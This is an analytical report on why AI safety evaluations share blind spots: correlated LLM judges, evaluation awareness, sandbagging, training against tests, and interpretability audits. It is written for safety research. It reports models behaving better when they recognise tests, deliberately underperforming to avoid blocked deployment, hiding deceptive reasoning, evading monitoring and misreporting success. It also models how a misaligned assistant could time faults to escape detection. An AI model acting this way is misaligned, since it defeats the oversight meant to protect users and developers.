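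Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from one carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

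Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

The causes were ordinary mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others.

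About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that programmers and their tests may catch unusual mistakes easily, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately the common ones. Similarly, an AI developer that fixes whatever its tests reveal may be left with a model whose remaining faults are those that most tests miss.

Redundancy still helped a great deal in the experiment. An average version failed about 700 times in a million tests, while the published counts imply that both members of a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. If failures were independent, pairs would have failed together only 0.4 times, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated joint failures by a factor of more than 30.

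Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. More tests cannot settle the matter for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates such systems require.

### When AI models do the judging

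Developers now use language models to question other models and to score the answers. A model that scores another's output is called a judge. Using several judges gives less protection if they make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. In one dataset, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Some of the excess may be because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, but that would not make the models' agreement better evidence.

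Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often. More accurate models did too, even when their developers and designs differed. Kim and colleagues also used models as judges and found that each one overstated the accuracy of weaker models. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure is

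(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would show if they erred independently. They had nine judges score the written answers of 39 models. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, and the link remained after they controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model, from Meta, 67%. On multiple-choice versions of such questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

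Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, but did not establish why. If the trend continues, independent judges will be hardest to find for the most capable models, which need them most.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the correlation formula, the nine were therefore worth 2.18 independent judges, and no number of equally correlated judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model. Nine independent judges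 with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About one in six of the average judge's errors was shared by all nine. If the same were true of the misses in the running example, the blind spot would cover about 3% of dangerous models. This figure is only an illustration, because classifying sentences is very different from detecting danger, and people disagreed about many of these items.

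Newer models are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each pair. Each model chose correctly more than 90% of the time on one standard dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models provided as much as about 3.5.

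Hossain and colleagues also show how a correlation can mislead. In one experiment, they changed the answer key to make the majority wrong on pairs where a group of judges with a known bias already favoured the wrong answer. As they changed more of the key, strong majorities became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so by the formula the judges would have been worth 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4.

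Mixing different kinds of judge helps by making the group less correlated, but the group isn't necessarily better if the added judges are much less accurate. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the group's worth from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed group of eleven was 91.5% accurate by majority vote, slightly below the 93.3% that the three leading models from different companies achieved.

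### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 are an example of these dependencies. In the main audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic used a version of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This auditor played users, invented results for the tools that Opus 4.6 tried to use, and looked for signs of misbehaviour. It carried out about 2,400 investigations, based on some 770 starting instructions that Anthropic's researchers had written. The same kind of model then scored the transcripts. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 behaved about as well as Opus 4.5.

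Here a model evaluated its successor, which came from the same developer and probably had much of the same training. The findings of Goel and colleagues suggest that such a judge could give scores that are too high. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than the scores themselves, because the judge may have inflated both.

Anthropic also compared Opus 4.6 with other companies' models using Petri, its publicly available auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 carried out 362 investigations of each model, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored the results. Opus 4.6 scored best or close to best on the safety measures. Because the scorers came from three companies, favouritism towards Claude is a less likely explanation for this result. But all three scored the same transcripts, so they couldn't detect a dangerous behaviour that neither auditor had elicited.

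By changing the kind of test, Anthropic found a weakness in Opus 4.6 that thousands more text conversations might not have revealed. In a small trial, it let the auditor give the model a simulated computer with a screen and ordinary office programs. The model used a spreadsheet to write instructions for making mustard gas, and the trial produced some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly, so the weakness was not new.

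The other finding came from Andon Labs, an outside company that was mainly measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending-machine business. The model tried to fix prices with competitors and considered not paying a refund it had promised a customer. Its instructions had strongly encouraged it to maximise profit, so this may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Still, the company found a problem worth investigating even though it was not looking for misbehaviour.

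### Why tests share their misses

Several causes can produce a blind spot, and hiring another team removes only some of them:

- Models used as testers have learned from much of the same text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge, and lists shared training as one of several possible causes that its data could not separate.
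- Testers start from similar lists of dangers. If nobody has thought of a danger, no team will write a test for it.
- Teams use the same tools. A tool that only simulates text conversations cannot reveal what a model does with a screen and a mouse.
- Testers may all put too little effort into drawing out a model's abilities. Any team that tested GPT-4 Turbo's hacking without better tools would have greatly underestimated it.
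- Testers may have similar incentives. A company's staff want the launch to go ahead, and outside testers may need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model.

A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would create another shared blind spot, this time across every test of behaviour.

### Do outside evaluators add independence?

Outside evaluators are most clearly independent of developers in their incentives. A government institute loses no revenue if a launch is delayed, so it has less reason to overlook an awkward result. Its methods determine whether it would also miss different dangers than the developer would.

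The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. Anthropic said the institute's findings largely supported its own. How much this agreement adds depends on how much the two sets of tests had in common.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute tested three earlier Claude models and GPT-5. The researchers built on Petri, software from Claude's developer, Anthropic, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run the simulated conversations, even when Sonnet 4.5 was itself the model under test. They had a good reason for choosing it, since it performed best in their early trials, but the result was a government test that used both Anthropic's software and one of its models.

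Souly and colleagues at the institute wrote their own scenarios and built a more realistic imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from the standard tool to be more test-like than theirs 74% of the time. The researchers also had people check a sample of the cases that an automated grader had flagged as sabotage, and every case in the sample was a false alarm. This check guarded against wrongly accusing a model, but it could not reveal sabotage that the grader missed, because it covered only flagged cases.

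Outside evaluators add some independence. They help most when the developer misses problems because it doesn't want to look for them, and less when the misses come from tools or assumptions that both teams share. Working in a different organisation is not enough to make a team's misses independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the shared faults in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities.

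A developer commissioning an outside test could therefore ask the testers to use different tools and judge models, and to write their list of dangers without seeing the developer's. The testers would have to build things that already exist, and their first versions might be worse. Their results would also be harder to compare with earlier ones.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Engineers in safety-critical industries sometimes support one safety claim with two different arguments. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed a simplified case where the claim is that a system fails less than once in every thousand times it is called on. One argument rests on running the system many times without a failure, and the other on a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification.

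A mistake in the specification can undermine both the proof and the testing, even though the two arguments look very different. It makes the proof irrelevant, and the people who decide which test results count as correct may have relied on the same specification. In one plausible example, adding the proof reduced the remaining doubt to a third of what it had been with testing alone, a substantial gain but much less than one might expect from two strong and apparently unrelated arguments.

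Littlewood and Wright also found that a second argument that wholly supports the claim can leave an observer less confident. Something similar can happen in the running example. Suppose that models in the 2% blind spot never set off an alarm, even a false one, while safe models set one off at random in 5% of tests. The chance of danger falls to 0.026% after four clear results and then starts to rise, because a safe model becomes less and less likely to have avoided a false alarm. After 100 clear results, the chance is 3.3%, higher than before testing.

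The same questions arise when a developer relies on several layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques all fail in the same circumstances.

The case for layers is that nobody has a technique reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe on its own, and layers whose failures partly overlap still reduce the risk. If 1% of situations defeat all ten layers and the other failures are independent, the chance of disaster is about 1%, compared with 10% for one layer alone. The danger in relying on layers is that someone who multiplies the ten failure rates will think the system is 100 million times safer than it is.

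Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. Some less established techniques had different weaknesses, but several of these techniques would be expensive or make the systems less capable. The comparison rests on Dung and Mai's own judgement, which they call exploratory, and leaves out safety tests. They think safety tests are promising as a further layer because such tests differ so much from the seven techniques.

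They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual circumstances to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. In the running example, a second test that always gives the same result as the first is worth nothing, even with 80% sensitivity. A test with only 40% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would add about $31m if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. An interpretability audit might be such a test.

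## Models that behave differently when tested

In the running example, a dangerous model sets off the test 80% of the time. But a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness whether or not the model says so. If the model then behaves better than it would with real users, the test is less sensitive than its designers think. Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test, which makes a model look less capable than it is.

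Ordinary products have also passed tests by behaving differently during them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. People wrote that software on purpose, but *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) also lists cases that nobody intended. In one, researchers tried to keep digital organisms from evolving fast replication by checking their replication rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other episodes. The organisms had no plan, and a model would not need one either if its training favoured behaving differently in tests than in use.

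### Passing 1,000 tests

Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI coding assistant that might put security holes into the code it writes. A company runs it on 1,000 tests and releases it only if they reveal no fault. If it is released, customers use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means it favours writing faulty code once released. An aligned assistant never does so.

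In the simplest version, a misaligned assistant puts a fault into 1% of its work, both in tests and in use. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If an assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned are therefore below 1 in 20,000.

Next, suppose that a misaligned assistant is strategic but cannot tell tests from use. It picks the fault rate, p, that causes the most faults on average. A higher rate causes more faults after release but makes release less likely. The expected number of faults is

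(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p,

which is largest when p is 1/1,001. At that rate the assistant has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes it causes about 10 faults.

Finally, suppose that it can always tell. It then writes sound code in every test and faulty code in every use.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Chance that an assistant which passes is misaligned | Faults in 10,000 uses | Effect of running 10,000 tests instead |
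|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1% fault rate | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 | Almost no chance of passing |
| Strategic, cannot tell tests from use | 37% | 27% | 10 | Still 37%, but only 1 fault |
| Strategic, can tell | 100% | 50% | 10,000 | None |

When the assistant cannot tell whether it is being tested, a pass is weak evidence that it is aligned. The tests still prevent most of the harm, because a misaligned assistant must keep its fault rate very low to have a reasonable chance of release. Running more tests forces misaligned assistants to cause fewer faults, but does not catch more of them.

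The 37% figure assumes that a use in which the assistant writes sound code counts neither for nor against its goals. If such a use were worth even a thousandth as much to it as a use with a fault, its best fault rate would be zero, because any fault would put too many future uses at risk. If sound code counted against its goals as much as a fault counted toward them, its best fault rate would be just over one half, and the tests would almost certainly catch it. Nobody knows which of these assumptions would fit a real misaligned model, so the 37% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

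A real model might recognise some situations and not others. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a version in which each task either settles whether it is a test or gives no information. If real use is often recognisable, a misaligned model can do best by misbehaving only when it is sure a task is real. It then passes every test, however many the company runs. If 1% of real uses were unmistakable, the model could still cause 100 faults after any number of clean tests. If tests are often recognisable and real use seldom is, an ambiguous task is probably real, so the model's best chance to misbehave is on ambiguous tasks, and ambiguous tests can catch it. Evaluators therefore need to know how recognisable both their tests and real use are.

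All of these versions assume that the company notices every fault. A model could misbehave even in tests if evaluators would overlook the harm or mistake it for an honest error. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating the results as facts about real systems, and in particular against concluding that enough tests would reduce the harm to any desired level.

### The effect on the value of a test

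Suppose half of the dangerous models in the running example pass by changing their behaviour during the test, and the test still catches 80% of the others. Its sensitivity halves to 40%, but its value falls by more than half, from $350m to about $150m, because false alarms still cost $49.5m. Once about 88% of dangerous models change their behaviour, a flag no longer raises the probability of danger above the break-even point of 1.96%, and the test is worth nothing.

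A developer who would hold an untested model loses the value of the test much sooner.

| Share of dangerous models that pass by changing behaviour | Value if the prior is 1% (default: release) | Value if the prior is 5% (default: hold) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $350m | $403m |
| 10% | $310m | $203m |
| 20% | $270m | $3m |
| 50% | $150m | $0 |
| 80% | $30m | $0 |
| 88% | $0 | $0 |

A developer who starts at 1% uses the test to find models to stop, and still benefits from every dangerous model it catches. If the developer starts at 5%, the test is for finding models that are safe enough to release, so the developer has to be able to trust a result that shows no danger. Evaluation awareness makes that result less trustworthy, and once a fifth of dangerous models change their behaviour when tested, this developer has almost no reason to test.

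Running more tests of the same kind recovers little of the lost value. If the same half of dangerous models pass every test of behaviour, any number of such tests is worth at most $250m in total. A second copy of the test adds about $7m, compared with $33m in the original example. The developer should also change its rule and hold a model only if both copies flag it, because a model flagged by only one now has a 1.7% chance of being dangerous.

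### How often models recognise tests

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) measured how often o3, one of the company's reasoning models, wrote that it was in an alignment test. Alignment tests examine how a model tends to behave, not how capable it is. On these tests, the share of samples containing such a statement rose from 2% to 20.6% while OpenAI was training the model to solve hard problems. This was before any safety training, and the training tasks included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

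They also tracked what they call "metagaming", a model's broader habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor its work. This became more common on capability tests too. Longer reasoning does not explain the change, since in one test metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

Metagaming was rare in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. In none of these cases did the model show awareness that it was in real use. This is mildly reassuring, because the worst cases in the Kovařík model require an AI that recognises real use, but the results cover only what the models wrote down.

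In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a short training run meant to reduce scheming. The researchers filtered out every example that mentioned being in a test, but the model's awareness of being tested still rose. Hobbhahn expects the same at any company that trains models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Size seems to matter too, since Longterm Wiki reports that awareness grew predictably with size across 15 openly available models.

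The pattern is not confined to one company or country:

- Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several leading Chinese models recognise safety tests and adjust their behaviour. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on its measure of evaluation awareness.
- Apollo Research found the highest rate of stated awareness it had seen in Meta's Muse Spark, as *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts. The model also acted covertly and sandbagged in ways that would preserve its deployment.
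- Anthropic put the figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 at 43% of the transcripts in its automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

These percentages are not comparable, because OpenAI counted statements in a model's reasoning, while Anthropic also looked for awareness that the model did not state. A model that often writes "this may be a test" may be easier to assess than one that recognises tests just as often but never mentions it.

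### When a tester declines to give a result

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Longterm Wiki, the model was so aware of being tested that Apollo could not meaningfully assess its alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had reported no sabotage attempts by an early version of the model.

Apollo's refusal added nothing to the case for or against release, so its value in the running example's terms was zero. An untrustworthy clear result could have been worth much less than zero. The developer described earlier, with a prior of 10%, lost an average of $145m per model by treating a clear result as proof of safety. If half of dangerous models pass by changing their behaviour, that average loss rises to about $2.1bn. It is therefore useful for a tester to withhold clear results it doubts, although the developer must then decide without the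 tester's help, and a developer that wants to release may treat the lack of a result as approval.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic asks for this in the document that sets out Claude's intended character. Claude may point out that it could be in a test, but Anthropic wants it to behave as if the consequences may be real. The value of a test depends on how far the model's behaviour shifts when it recognises the test, and in which direction.

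The 43% figure does not settle this. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about what those choices were. Awareness could have turned a harmful act into a harmless one, or the reverse, or changed something of no importance.

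The complaint is fair, because the audit's value depends heavily on the answer. If the choices had no bearing on safety, the audit lost none of its value. If awareness suppressed harmful acts in all 43% of the transcripts, the audit would understate how often the model misbehaves, though it could still catch a dangerous model in the remaining 57%. In the worst case, the model recognised mainly the scenarios that gave it a chance to do serious harm, and the remaining transcripts, however numerous, would reveal little. Comparing the rate of harmful acts in transcripts with and without awareness would be a start, but it could mislead, because extreme scenarios may be both easier to recognise and more likely to provoke misbehaviour.

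An experiment avoids that difficulty by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind, run two days after the release of Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The experiment's task was a honeypot, a test designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. In some runs, the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

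| Model | Runs with a shortcut, without the statement | Runs with a shortcut, with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model took far fewer shortcuts when told that someone was measuring its behaviour, while the older one hardly changed. The result comes from one task and one wording, which peralice picked because it had produced the most telling change in earlier work. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

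Even so, running a test more often can partly make up for a model's restraint during testing. If a model takes shortcuts in 34% of runs, ten independent runs have a 98% chance of revealing at least one. At 7%, ten runs have a 52% chance, and reaching 98% takes about 57 runs. Repetition can therefore help an evaluator find out whether the model ever takes shortcuts, but not how often it takes them outside tests, because further runs would only confirm the 7%. If the rate in tests fell to zero, repetition would not help with either question.

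Peralice also found that Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. However, Fable 5.2 did exploit flaws in a separate task that was not a honeypot. Its low rate may therefore be partly due to recognizing the honeypots, and not only to greater honesty, though one further task is weak evidence.

### When models do worse in tests

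Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. In the tests, agents working on long tasks came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles and had to decide how to respond. The real cases called for a comparable decision. All six models succeeded less often in the tests, and for some the difference was substantial.

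Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to models misjudging what a test is for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. To check this explanation, Hsu and Arnesen told agents different things about the test they were in. Telling agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. When agents were given an objective, their performance improved substantially if it was correct and worsened substantially if it was wrong.

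Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model can correctly infer that it is in an alignment test, then wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including a dangerous one. In their study of o3, metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour, and in many tests the rate of bad behaviour stayed high while metagaming increased.

The experiment on Fable 5.2, in which a single added statement cut shortcuts by four-fifths, can be reconciled with Hsu and Arnesen's result if models respond mainly to what they think a test is about. The statement revealed both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective.

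Hsu and Arnesen's experiment shows that beliefs about the objective can change test results, but it doesn't show that these beliefs cause the whole gap between tests and real use. Part of the gap may arise because designers often build tests around hard or tempting situations, while real cases that call for comparable decisions may be easier. A better average in real use also doesn't mean that misbehaviour there is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% included a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% included a severe case of misrepresenting success, such as falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved the work.

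When safe models do worse in tests than in use, the false-alarm rate goes up. In the running example, an increase from 5% to 15% reduces the value of the test from $350m to about $251m, and at about 40% the test is worth nothing. Unlike in the earlier case, the loss comes from holding back safe models rather than releasing dangerous ones.

The two biases do not offset each other, because both reduce the test's value. If half of dangerous models hide their behaviour and safe models also set off three times as many false alarms, the test is worth only about $51m. A developer that averaged over all its models might find little difference between behaviour in tests and in use, and wrongly conclude that the test was sound. Measuring this difference separately for serious and trivial misbehaviour would make that mistake less likely.

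### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging matters most for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a low score can help clear a model for release. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya used, the model answered questions after learning that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment. O3 deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples at the end of its problem-solving training, and in 10.8% by the time OpenAI released it. The safety training in between had not removed the behaviour. When the researchers reversed the incentive, so that a low score would block deployment, reasoning about the test did not increase over training as it had under the original incentive.

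Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early case in which awareness had the opposite effect. Claude 3.7 planned to give wrong answers in a biology test, since a high score would have prevented its deployment. It then reasoned that the test's real purpose might be to see whether it would do this, and answered correctly. The developer got an accurate score but learned little about what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test of its honesty.

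Sandbagging makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, but it doesn't make a high score less reliable. Occasional sandbagging matters little if testers count the best of many attempts, because a model that underperforms in one attempt out of nine still shows its ability in the other eight.

Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4.6. It tested several versions from different points in training, including some without safety training, and based its final capability assessment on the highest scores that any version achieved. An ability would have stayed hidden only if every version underperformed. But all the versions came from the same training run, so a tendency to underperform that appeared early could be present in each.

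### Training against a test

A developer that finds a problem will usually try to train it away, and the failed test is a convenient target. After enough training, the model passes. It may have improved in general, improved only in situations that resemble the test, or learned to conceal the problem. The score is the same in all three cases, so the developer can no longer use the test to tell which one happened.

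Kovařík and colleagues recount that OpenAI penalised a reasoning model for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the signs while keeping the undesirable behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that, in a test that tempts a model to falsify a log, safety training cut o3's misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% of samples and its metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. They cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or still reasons about oversight without writing it down. They argue that developers need a trustworthy way to measure such reasoning before training against it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the training removed it or hid it.

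In the running example, such training beats holding the flagged models only if it truly fixes more than about 86% of the dangerous ones. Suppose the developer tests 10,000 models, retrains the 575 that are flagged until they pass, and then releases all 10,000. Eighty of the 575 are dangerous. If retraining fixes half of those and teaches the other half only to pass, the plan is worth $694m per model. That is better than releasing every model untested, at $490m, but worse than holding the flagged ones, at $840.5m.

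The developer does much better if it keeps a second test out of training and uses it to check the retrained models. If the second test has the usual error rates and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, this check raises the value of the plan by about $157m, from $694m to about $851m. That is nearly five times what a second copy was worth in the original example, although the developer runs the second test on fewer than 6% of its models. The gain disappears if the developer trains on the second test too, or if the models that learned to pass the first test also learned to pass similar ones.

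This problem is central to a dispute about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a honeypot that imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, Sol, misbehaved in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that Astra did only two to three times better than Sol in more realistic work environments. In simulated coding work, Astra showed the most serious kind of misbehaviour that the post discusses about half as often as Sol, and milder kinds almost exactly as often. The post takes this as a sign that OpenAI trained away particular failures without correcting their underlying cause, and says the results are hard to explain otherwise.

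The figures fit that account, but also others. Astra may have recognised the honeypot more often than the realistic tasks. Or OpenAI may have made more progress against the most flagrant misbehaviour, which the honeypot provokes, than against the everyday kind. In each case, the realistic tasks are the better guide to what users will meet. Halving serious misbehaviour is a worthwhile improvement, but a developer that relied on the honeypot would have thought the problem solved.

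### Narrowing the gap

Evaluators can draw their tests from real use. OpenAI says that one weakness of traditional evaluations is that models recognise them as tests, and that many of its own evaluations avoid this problem because they come from real traffic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* replays real conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. The researchers compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its behaviour after release. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of behaviour whose rate changed by more than half. Tests built from deliberately challenging prompts got 7 right, about as many as would be expected by chance.

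Thirteen cases is a small number, and the method works best for behaviour common enough to show up in a sample. Old conversations also cannot include the new uses people will find for a more capable model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access.

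Two proposals from November 2026 would instead limit what models can infer. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests that companies remove details of particular tests and oversight methods from training text. Cam believes this is feasible but admits that the case rests on intuition and conceptual argument, with experiments still under way. If the details also had to stay out of public documents, outsiders would find it harder to check a company's tests.

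*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes making real use look more like a test, so that a misaligned model could never be sure its actions were unobserved. The Kovařík model gives this idea some support. In the case where tests are useless, the AI behaves well until it is certain it is in real use, and removing that certainty restores the pressure to behave. But Brazilek and Ornament offer their proposal for discussion and have not tested it. It could also backfire with models like those Hsu and Arnesen studied, which do worse in tests when they misjudge the objective.

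Developers can also rely less on tests when arguing that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment in its models if it shows up across many situations. The report cites alignment tests, but also experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately training models to be misaligned, and the particular way Anthropic trained the current models. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. That would weaken the evidence from earlier models as well as the current test results, because Anthropic's experience with those models came partly from tests.

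## What interpretability audits add

A dangerous model that recognises behavioural tests can pass all of them. An interpretability audit might still catch it, because auditors examine what the model computes as well as what it writes. So an audit can be worth doing even if it misses more dangerous models overall than behavioural tests do.

In one version of the running example, half of the dangerous models pass every behavioural test by changing their behaviour. Of 10,000 models, the first test clears 60 dangerous ones and 9,405 safe ones. Fifty of the 60 recognise tests, so a second copy of the test can catch only some of the other ten. The alternative is an audit that flags 40% of dangerous models, whether or not they recognise tests, and 1% of safe ones.

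| Second check | Dangerous models caught, out of 60 | Safe models flagged, out of 9,405 |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the test | 8 | 470 |
| The audit | 24 | 94 |

The audit catches three times as many dangerous models, although its sensitivity is only 40%, half the 80% that the test was designed to have. But the audit's error rates in this example are invented. A model that has passed the first test has a 0.63% chance of being dangerous, and a flag from the audit matters only if it raises that chance above 1.96%. The audit must therefore flag dangerous models at least 3.1 times as often as safe ones. An audit that catches 40% of dangerous models is useless if it also flags more than about 13% of safe ones.

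### What auditors look at

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Auditors can record all of these numbers but can't understand them just by reading them. Anthropic used several tools to interpret the activations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as deception. Anthropic trained one on activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then tracked features related to deception, distress and evaluation awareness in a fraction of the transcripts from the model's later training.

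Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers record the activations for two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the prompt says the model is being tested. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that roughly represents that idea. While the model works on something else, researchers can add this direction to the activations to strengthen the idea, or subtract it to weaken it. If the model's behaviour changes, the internal signal probably has some influence on that behaviour.

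An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples and tested them on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One kind of secret-keeping model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

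For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a variant that writes free-form descriptions of activations instead of answering questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, so nobody needs to know beforehand what an activation means.

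These tools helped explain two oddities in Opus 4.6. One arose in a test where a calculation tool returned 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which suggested a deliberate lie. Anthropic then traced which features had influenced the answer and found that the model had relied on its own result of 491, which it had worked out while reading the question. The written descriptions mentioned deception only once the model was giving its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

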